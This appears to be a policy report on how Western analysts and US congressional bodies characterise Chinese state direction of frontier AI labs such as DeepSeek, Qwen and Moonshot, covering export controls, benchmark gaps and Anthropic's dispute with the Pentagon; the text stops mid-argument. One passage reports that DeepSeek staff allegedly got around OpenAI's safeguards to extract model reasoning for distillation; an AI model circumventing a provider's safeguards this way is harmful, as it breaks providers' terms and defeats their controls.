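# How Western analysts describe the Chinese state's direction of frontier AI labs

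## The labs, the Chinese state and the analysts who describe them

China's frontier AI labs are the Chinese companies and institutes that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available level. Most of the leading labs are companies, including start-ups and arms of large internet groups. The Communist Party treats AI as a national priority and has wide powers over business, but Western analysts disagree about how much the state directs what the labs do. US congressional bodies, intelligence agencies and some think tanks describe the labs as instruments or beneficiaries of state strategy. Many China scholars emphasize private founders, fierce competition and a central government that coordinates less than its plans suggest. The disagreement matters for American policy, above all for the limits on chip sales to China and the argument that the United States has to win an AI race.

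### The developers

Eight companies come up again and again in this debate.

| Developer | What it is | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, with the fund's money | V3, R1, V4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Cloud-computing arm of the listed e-commerce group | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors | Kimi |
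| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Beijing company that came out of Tsinghua University; its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and state entities | GLM |
| MiniMax | Young Shanghai company that makes text and video models | MiniMax, Hailuo |
| StepFun | Young Shanghai company that makes text, image and speech models | Step |
| ByteDance | Internet group behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok | Doubao |
| Tencent | Internet and games group behind the messaging app WeChat | Hunyuan |

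The field is wider than these eight. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meituan, a food-delivery company, had a model near the top of the open-weight rankings they reproduced. By October 2026, Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, did too. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, named Xiaomi's MiMo among the strong models that Moonshot's newest release had just overtaken.

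These companies differ more in money and chips than in ownership. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power, so they each focus on one flagship model at a time. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can afford to develop a family of models in different sizes, which bring customers to its cloud.

The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit state research institute, opened in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state institute, followed in 2020 with support from Shanghai's city government. Both train models and publish research, but unlike the companies, they rely largely on public money and have no shareholders. Analysts disagree about the state's role in the companies, but few dispute that it influences the institutes' work.

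The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, describes Zhejiang Lab, in DeepSeek's home province, as a 2017 joint venture between the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Z.ai, which has university origins and both private and state investors, is closer to the boundary than DeepSeek.

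### The state bodies and their plans

"The Chinese state" covers many offices with different jobs. The State Council, the cabinet headed by Premier Li Qiang, issues the national AI plans within a political line that the Communist Party sets. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning. In 2022 it launched a scheme that sends computing work from the crowded coast to data centres in western provinces with cheap power. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and in March 2026 it published the first national set of standards for humanoid robots. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and polices what chatbots may say.

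None of these bodies has been in charge of AI throughout. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced how the lead moved. The science ministry led after 2017, in a period of heavy investment and few rules. The internet regulator took over from 2020, when Beijing was confident of its technology and cracked down on its big internet companies. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the Chinese economy was weak, the NDRC gained influence because the leadership wanted growth. The researchers see a cycle in which Beijing loosens its grip when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The pattern is based on less than a decade of policy, and the researchers themselves think it may not hold, since Chinese AI now looks strong while the economy does not.

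Provinces and cities carry out much of national policy. They turn national slogans into local targets, subsidies and research parks, and they compete with each other for companies. Local officials have a personal incentive, since a visible success in a sector Beijing favours helps them get promoted.

The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, one of the three national plans most relevant to this report, set a goal for China to become a global leader in AI by 2030. It put the science ministry, local governments and state investment funds to work on that goal. At the time, AI mostly meant face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and chatbots like today's did not exist.

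The second plan is AI Plus, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. It started as a broad slogan in the government's 2024 work report and gained concrete targets in August 2025, according to SCMP's *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth* (2025). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that adoption of new AI applications such as agents is meant to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and that China is meant to be an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The formal text, the State Council of China's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), is an instruction to provincial governments and central ministries, which then write their own versions. The planning commission and the energy administration, for instance, produced one for the energy sector. The labs stand to gain from the plan because it also calls for more data, computing power and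 talent, and for a flourishing open-source ecosystem. But its targets measure how many people and businesses use AI, not how good the best model is.

In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. An essay in American Affairs counted more than fifty mentions of AI in it, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan. The plan commits the state to carry out AI Plus in full and to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". It also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, which is closer to what frontier labs do. The essay argues that the central government has still not settled on one path for AI and is backing several, from large language models to robots that learn by acting in the physical world.

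### The Western observers

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its members, who hold hearings, report to Congress every year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and propose new laws. The House of Representatives set up its Select Committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023. The committee investigates companies and publishes its findings, but it cannot advance bills of its own.

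US intelligence agencies, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, warn the government about threats. They publish a yearly threat assessment and occasional public advisories, usually without the supporting evidence. In September 2026, for example, federal agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Analysts responded that this was not the only reason the Chinese companies were catching up. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes much of their progress to efficiency.

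The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has a narrower job. It tests AI models, including Chinese ones, and mostly reports on what they can do.

Think tanks are harder to sort because the same institution often writes for officials who want options for competing with China and also employs people who have followed Chinese technology policy for years. Examples include Carnegie and the RAND Corporation in the United States and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates many of the Chinese documents that other analysts rely on. Academic China scholars work from Chinese-language sources, company records and interviews, and tend to know one part of the system very well, such as local government finance or internet regulation.

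Analysts' jobs shape the questions they ask. A committee with a mandate to study competition with the Communist Party will look for a company's ties to the party, while a scholar of local government will look for cities bidding against each other. Both can be right about what they find, and much of the disagreement between analysts begins with these different questions.

### Chip export controls

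Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US government imposed them on the most powerful chips for training large language models and on the equipment that makes advanced chips. It did so because training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, American companies (chiefly Nvidia) design the best ones, and China cannot yet make equally good ones in large numbers. The government has since changed the rules several times, mostly to tighten them and sometimes to loosen them.

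At first the controls did less than either side expected. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed new ones that stayed just inside the limits, so the Carnegie Endowment researchers judge the early effect "modest". In late 2022, though, the controls looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI. They also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to economise on computing power. Many adopted a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them at a time, so it takes far less computing power to run than its size suggests. Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek with a particularly effective version of the design, which was invented outside China.

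### DeepSeek's R1 becomes a political event

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came with open weights and a licence that allowed almost any use. Within days Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US stock-market history. American politicians and commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

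People who followed the field closely were less surprised. A month earlier, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 points against 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis. American Affairs describes R1's technical advances as overstated and the reaction as mainly a sign of how complacent Americans had become.

R1 became a political issue because it came from China. The export controls were supposed to keep China behind, but DeepSeek, a company few people in Washington had heard of, had come close to the best American models. One could conclude that the controls had failed, had leaked, or needed more time. Each conclusion came with a view of DeepSeek itself, so the question of who stood behind the company, which had previously concerned only a few specialists, came up in hearings and on front pages.

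Both camps can find support in DeepSeek's record. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it succeeded with limited, if any, direct help from the state. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had made the company known. DeepSeek and the state quickly grew closer after R1. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems, and some of its staff reportedly faced travel restrictions. An analyst could therefore see DeepSeek as a hedge fund's research project in 2024 and as a company surrounded by officials a few months later.

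The Carnegie Endowment researchers add that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by the success. The researchers infer this from how Beijing behaved afterwards. If the leaders were surprised, it is hard to see R1 as something the state ordered.

### How close the labs are at the end of 2026

The gap is somewhere between three and eight months on most measures, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. The newest figure is at the low end. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. R1 had been 130 days behind at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a Chinese company leads among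 open-weight models by about three months.

The gap is wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the results DeepSeek chose to report put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and also finds a wider gap on private tests, with open models trailing by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not.

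U.S. policymakers had been counting on a lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Government testers soon found that American models still had some of that lead, at least in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models got to between 28 and 29. The model was also given 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target runs, while the American models did so in about 20 tasks.

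All of these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the gap between the labs differs from the one between their products.

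## What "state-directed" can mean

The phrase "state-directed" can cover a ministry that reads a lab's research papers, a city that pays for part of the lab's computing power, and a party committee that chooses the lab's projects. Of these, only the committee could tell the lab to drop one model and start on another. The table separates five relations that a state can have with a lab. These categories are this report's own, and the scholars discussed below divide the subject differently.

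| Relation | What the state does | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knows what a lab is doing and does not stop it | Briefings, inspections or compulsory filings before a release | Officials who react to the release with surprise |
| Support | Gives a lab money, computing power, land, orders or other help | Subsidy records, shareholdings, government contracts | Accounts in which founders, customers or private investors paid for the work |
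| Steering | Changes a lab's choices through incentives, rules or access, without deciding for it | A lab changes course after a new rule or subsidy, while similar labs outside its reach do not | The lab had already chosen that course, or labs everywhere choose it |
| Compulsion | Can force a lab to act against its own wishes, whether or not it has done so | A legal or other power whose penalties the lab cannot escape; for actual use, an order that the lab opposed and obeyed | A lab that refuses and carries on without serious harm |
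| Command | Sets a lab's research aims and takes its main decisions | State bodies appoint the managers, approve the research plan and decide on releases | Founders who change the plan without asking anyone |

Several of these relations can hold at once, and none guarantees the next. For example, officials can know about a lab without knowing where its research is heading. Beijing knew of DeepSeek after V3, yet R1's success apparently still surprised it.

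Money is also weak evidence of control. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, report that Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research on AI models and their training. A company that takes this money still decides what to train unless the grant has conditions, and those conditions are much stronger evidence of steering than the size of the grant.

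Steering always means influencing a particular choice. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, used cheap electricity and land to attract data centres from companies such as Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. This influenced where the companies put their servers, but not necessarily what they ran on them.

Compulsion means that a state could force a lab to act, even if it has never given the lab an order. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services, which is evidence that the state has this power but not that it has used it on a lab. A state can also compel a lab that it gives no support, or one that it is trying to drive out of business. A lab that obeys one order, such as to withhold a model from foreigners, may still choose all its own research. Command is a much stronger claim, because it concerns the lab's everyday running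 and not just occasional conflicts.

### Two tests

Two questions help to sort a particular case. Would the lab have acted differently without the state? And who wins when the two disagree?

DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lab would have acted differently without state direction. DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in The Wire China that a planned investment in DeepSeek by a national AI fund would align the company's products more closely with the domestic supply chain, as part of what she calls "platform state capitalism". But the work with Huawei came before the investment, and US export controls had also given DeepSeek a commercial reason to want a Chinese supplier, regardless of Beijing's views.

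Beijing may still have influenced it. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that push state-linked clouds and data centres from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones. Measuring that influence would require knowing what a lab with the same chip shortage but no official encouragement would have done. No such lab exists, so analysts have to rely on timing, what founders said beforehand that they wanted, and what labs in other countries did in a similar position.

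Asking who wins when a lab and the state disagree avoids this problem, but outsiders rarely see such disagreements in China. A lab and a ministry may be on good terms because they want the same thing, or because the lab gave way before the disagreement became public.

The two questions can also have different answers. A government might get its way in every dispute with a lab but change very little if the disputes were few and minor. It might also change a lab greatly through subsidies without ever overruling it.

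### Party-state capitalism

The nearest concept in the scholarly literature is "party-state capitalism". In ordinary state capitalism, the state is a dominant owner or investor in an economy that also has markets and private companies. In *Party-state capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that this no longer describes China well, and that the Communist Party now puts its political survival above economic development. In their view, the party still owns companies and intervenes in markets, but it increasingly uses its power to discipline private capital, and it expects both entrepreneurs and foreign companies operating in China to keep to the party line.

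An earlier paper by Rithmire (2020) lists three signs of the change: the party-state pushes further into markets, state and private ownership take on each other's functions and interests, and dealings with foreign capital become political.

The concept's main contribution here is the idea that ownership is a poor measure of control. A founder can hold every share in a company and still have reason to fear the party. The concept also leads to a testable prediction that where a lab's commercial success threatens something the party regards as vital to its survival, the party should prevail, even if growth suffers.

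Party-state capitalism describes an economy, so the concept is vaguer about any single lab. "Discipline" can mean an ordinary antitrust fine, a quiet warning or the destruction of a business. Entrepreneurs can also be expected to keep to the party line and still have a good deal of freedom in research. A lab could censor its chatbot as the rules require but choose its own training methods. Knowing that China has party-state capitalism is a reason to expect that the state could compel a lab, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular lab works under command.

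In *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (2022), Pearson and her co-authors explain the Western reaction as a security dilemma, in which one government's steps to protect itself look threatening to others and provoke countermeasures. Foreign governments saw state and private interests merging in China and began to treat Chinese companies as security risks. According to the published version, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, the European Commission went from calling Chinese companies' activities a "reciprocal benefit" to treating them as a major security liability in only three years. This helps explain why the state-directed framing spread, but it doesn't show how accurate the framing is for AI labs.

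### Cheng and Lim on private AI companies

Cheng and Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, study individual companies. They use corporate charters, annual reports and procurement contracts to examine the state as an investor, regulator and customer. Their sample is 15 "AI National Champions" that the science ministry named between 2017 and 2019. The ministry gave each one a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu.

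The state owned little of the 15 companies. Its average stake was 6.17% in December 2024, and it had no shares at all in ten of them. The average would be 3.6% without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state held 41.6%.

Even a small stake can give the state influence over a company. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, bought a stake in the speech-recognition company iFlytek and gained the right to nominate a member of a new board committee that advises on strategy, major investments and research priorities. But it agreed not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. A fund under the internet regulator has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. These "golden shares", often 1% of a company, can carry a veto over investments and senior appointments.

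When local governments regulate companies, they often enforce rules leniently and pay companies to follow national priorities. Companies also lobby the state. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has used his seat in the National People's Congress to submit more than 50 proposals, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat in the top political advisory body to press for rules that favour self-driving cars.

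Cheng and Lim's most original evidence is about the state as a customer. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues had argued that Chinese companies with police contracts innovate more because they gain access to government surveillance data. Cheng and Lim found contracts that forbid companies from using the data this way. When Yitu supplied face recognition to a railway police bureau, it had to return all the data, delete its copies and hand over the custom source code. Companies can break contracts, though, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal data sharing.

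All this fits support and steering better than command, at least for the companies in the sample. The paper is less clear about how steering works when nobody gives an instruction. Cheng and Lim write that companies align with the state "through internalized awareness of political expectations". (Here "awareness" means a company's awareness of what the state wants, the reverse of its meaning in the table above.) That may well be true, but a company that anticipates Beijing's wishes can behave just like one that has spotted a growing market, and the paper offers no way to tell them apart.

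The paper's evidence on political ties has a similar weakness. Cheng and Lim cite the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, who found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's top 100 private companies had formal ties to the party-state. If almost every large company has such ties, they cannot explain why one follows the state's wishes and another does not.

Two gaps matter especially for frontier AI. First, Cheng and Lim say little about compulsion, so their collaborative picture mostly describes relations when things are going well. Second, the ministry chose its champions when face recognition and smart cities were the prominent uses of AI. The sample includes Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Xiaomi, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun. Cheng and Lim mention DeepSeek mainly as an example of a company that trains on public data.

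### How "state-backed" changes its meaning

Cheng and Lim write of the champions that "only three of these firms are controlled by state-backed shareholders." In a footnote, they identify the firms as iFlytek, Hikvision and the insurer Ping An. Here "state-backed" describes the shareholders and means that the state owns them. A reader could easily apply the adjective to the companies and conclude that the state controls iFlytek.

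Cheng and Lim have the same problem themselves. They first count the state's small stakes in iFlytek and Ping An as control, but a page later they call the state a "non-controlling shareholder" in both companies and add that Ping An has no controlling shareholder at all.

Zhang uses the adjective differently when she writes of "China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund". The government launched this fund, financed it and set its purpose, which is close to command. If the fund took a minority stake in DeepSeek, a journalist could fairly call DeepSeek "state-backed" too, but the word would then mean only support. A reader who had just seen it applied to the fund could easily think that the government runs the lab.

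### American labs under the same tests

A description that fits American labs equally well doesn't distinguish Chinese labs from them. Anthropic is the best American lab to test such descriptions on, because its public dispute with the US government left a long court record.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic made special models for national-security users and allowed them uses that it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. This arrangement amounts to state support with some steering of the company's products. The sum was small, though, at most $100 million a year on average, or about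 0.2% of the annualised revenue of nearly $47 billion that Fortune (2026) reported for May 2026.

The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise he would declare it a military supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

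A government that cancels its own contract with a supplier is steering it, but one that forbids other companies to deal with the supplier is trying to compel it. The judge in California made much the same distinction in August when she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

The government did better in a federal appeals court in Washington. In September the court upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one, and found "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic petitioned the court in October. By November, more than half a year after the ban, neither side had clearly won, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s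 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

In another dispute, the US government got its way immediately. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to DW, which also reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

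The US government may also become a shareholder in AI labs. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reported that by the summer of 2026 it already owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing companies. OpenAI then discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a public fund. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

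A 5% stake would be larger than the Chinese state's holding in 11 of Cheng and Lim's 15 champions. It would also give Washington a financial interest in the decision whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Zhang worries that a government with shares in a lab may hesitate to regulate it. If so, public ownership could weaken the state's control over the lab.

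Awareness, support and steering therefore do not distinguish the two countries, except perhaps in degree, and neither does the power to compel. Command would distinguish them, but showing it requires evidence that Beijing sets the research aims of private labs, which shareholdings and subsidies do not provide.

The clearest difference is what a lab can do once the government has decided to force it. Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon and sued. A judge examined the government's four-page justification and rejected it. By May, three months after the ban, the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. No Chinese frontier lab is known to have publicly refused the armed forces or sued them. Pearson and her co-authors would expect a lab that did so to fare badly. But the Chinese armed forces may never have asked one of these labs for anything it was unwilling to give.

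## Congressional reports that portray the labs as instruments of the state

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the House Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee and the USCC published five documents that present Chinese AI labs as serving the state. All three bodies examined the labs while investigating other subjects, such as what a Chinese app does with Americans' data or which models American companies run on their servers. None had the job of finding out who runs the labs. The Homeland Security Committee, for example, oversees the protection of American networks and infrastructure. The three bodies' evidence is often first-hand on the subjects they were investigating, but mostly second-hand on the labs' relations with Beijing.

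### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together (South Asian Herald, *Congressional Report Flags China’s DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*). The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and that it alters its answers to suit party propaganda. It also found that DeepSeek very probably copied American models by distillation and appears to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that US rules now bar from export to China.

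The best evidence from the House Select Committee on the CCP concerns DeepSeek's ownership, and it describes a private company. The committee used Chinese corporate filings to establish that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls DeepSeek through a partnership that holds 99% of it, and it names no state shareholder. The committee also links Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, to $420 million of initial funding and to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek also uses.

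The connections to the state that the committee describes next are mostly matters of proximity. DeepSeek operates in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a subsidised district that the committee calls "explicitly guided by 'Xi Jinping Thought'", the party's official ideology. The phrase describes the district, not Liang's beliefs. The committee's source is a city plan for the AI industry from December 2021, before DeepSeek existed, and Chinese plans routinely invoke Xi's thought. An address in the corridor would be evidence of support if DeepSeek had received a grant or cheap rent there, but the committee doesn't mention either.

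The committee adds that Liang studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, but a professor's research interests are not evidence of any of the five relations between a state and a lab. It also says that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have "ties" to Zhejiang Lab, the provincial research institute, without explaining what the ties are.

The committee's claims about user data are better supported. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that the data go to China, where the law can oblige the company to hand them over. The evidence of a link to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, is weaker. Researchers at Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connects to China Mobile, but this may have an innocent explanation, since Chinese websites often verify users through their phone companies. The committee states flatly in its summary that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans'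 data through this infrastructure, but concedes in the body of the report that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed".

All this is evidence that Beijing could compel access to the data. The committee cites no case of Beijing doing so, but still concludes that the website and app act "as a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

The report's best evidence is on censorship. DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers in 85% of cases when the testing company Promptfoo asked it about politically sensitive topics. A 2023 regulation requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and American models, which it doesn't cover, answered such questions more freely. Together, the regulation and this difference in behaviour are good evidence of steering. The state can also compel compliance, since a Chinese company that ignores the regulation can't offer a chatbot to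 the public for long.

But the rule is about what a chatbot may say, and the committee draws a much broader conclusion from it, that DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests". It supports this partly by claiming that Chinese regulations demand "controllability" of algorithms to give the government direct influence over AI's decisions. For this claim it cites a science ministry regulation on the ethical review of research. In such documents, "controllable" usually means that people can supervise a system and stop it, which Western regulators also ask for.

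The last two findings have little to do with the state. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but it is in a good position to know because it can see how customers use its models. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of use. DeepSeek could have done that for its own benefit, and the committee gives no indication that an official asked it to.

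SemiAnalysis estimated the count of 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China when the estimate appeared, and which the committee wanted the government to restrict. Another 10,000 were A100s, the type that High-Flyer had bought before the controls of October 2022, and 10,000 were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The remaining 10,000 were H100s, which DeepSeek could not have imported legally. As evidence of smuggling, the committee writes that Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline in its notes makes a weaker claim, that Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case the media linked to Nvidia chips.

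### The commission's reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approaches AI through industry in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). It held six public hearings for the report and heard 50 expert witnesses. A chapter on manufacturing describes "interlocking innovation flywheels", in which progress in one sector quickly leads to progress in neighbouring sectors and production data feed back into research. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, calls this setting China's "state-directed industrial base".

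Here "state-directed" describes factories, suppliers and infrastructure. Beijing and the provinces have subsidised these for decades, so there is plenty of evidence of support and steering. We can infer very little from that evidence about how DeepSeek chooses what to train.

Luong, a senior policy analyst on the commission's staff, then applies the same adjective to AI. *Two Loops*, published in March 2026, has a section headed "Beijing's Blueprint: State-Directed Open AI". The paper's main argument is about two cycles that reinforce each other:

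1. Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Developers around the world adapt the models, and the labs and their rivals build on the results. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.
2. Chinese factories, logistics companies and robot makers put cheap models to work. Their use produces data that nobody can collect from the internet, and the data make the next models better. In one Guangdong factory, a camera system that checks products with AI cut equipment repair rates by 20%.

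The export controls slow the first cycle but have little effect on the second, which relies on small models and factory data. Luong therefore thinks Washington may be restricting the wrong part of the competition.

Most of the paper's evidence about the state is of support, mainly for data centres and users. Three inland regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. The government also subsidises the use of models that are already cheap. The results are mixed, with data centres in those regions using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Beijing has also set up a national data agency and changed its accounting rules so that companies can record data as an asset.

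Luong connects policy with the labs by citing the number of Chinese open models, which rose from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, and says this growth "correspond[s]" with state funding and policy. American open models rose from 213 to 622 in the same years. The Chinese count grew much faster proportionally, but it started from a small base just as ChatGPT was making technology companies want their own language models. Timing alone can't show how much of the growth the state caused.

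Luong is more careful in the text than in the heading. In the introduction, Luong calls it "an open question" whether China chose openness as a strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips. Luong adds in a footnote that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Baidu follow different technical paths, which one would not expect of labs working to a common research plan. The policy argument also doesn't depend on a blueprint, because factory data would improve Chinese models in the same way even if no official had ever spoken to a lab.

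In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on 18 November 2026, devotes a chapter to AI. The chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", presents China as trying to control the whole AI stack, from chipmaking equipment and chips through programming frameworks to models and applications.

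A single national bid for the whole stack is a reasonable description of what Beijing wants, but a poor guide to what it does at each layer. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that state support was concentrated on chips and frameworks, while models and applications received "much less direct state support". This balance may be changing, as the national AI fund's planned investment in DeepSeek suggests, but most of the state's extensive involvement in the Chinese AI stack is still in the chip industry.

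### The joint report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. Two Republican chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, signed this one. They had spent seven months investigating three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

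The congressional findings about these companies are new and well documented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. Anysphere built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, but the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

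The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that came with the report, lists what the committees examined: where the models come from, their data and training, possible distillation, how companies acquire them, and whether America has a good alternative. The list doesn't include who directs the labs. Yet the chairmen write in the report's foreword, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." In the longest of their five findings, at about seven pages, the committees call open-weight release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence".

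They seem to have believed something close to this from the beginning. In their opening letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, they wrote that Beijing had been "explicit" that the worldwide spread of open-weight AI served its interests.

"Answer to Beijing" could mean that the labs would have to obey an order if one came (compulsion) or that they routinely take orders from Beijing (command). The foreword offers four pieces of evidence.

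The State Council has a documented policy directing the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which shows that the state wants open models to spread. But a policy like this works through ministries and provinces, as AI Plus does. It is at most evidence of steering, since it does not show whether any lab released a model because of it.

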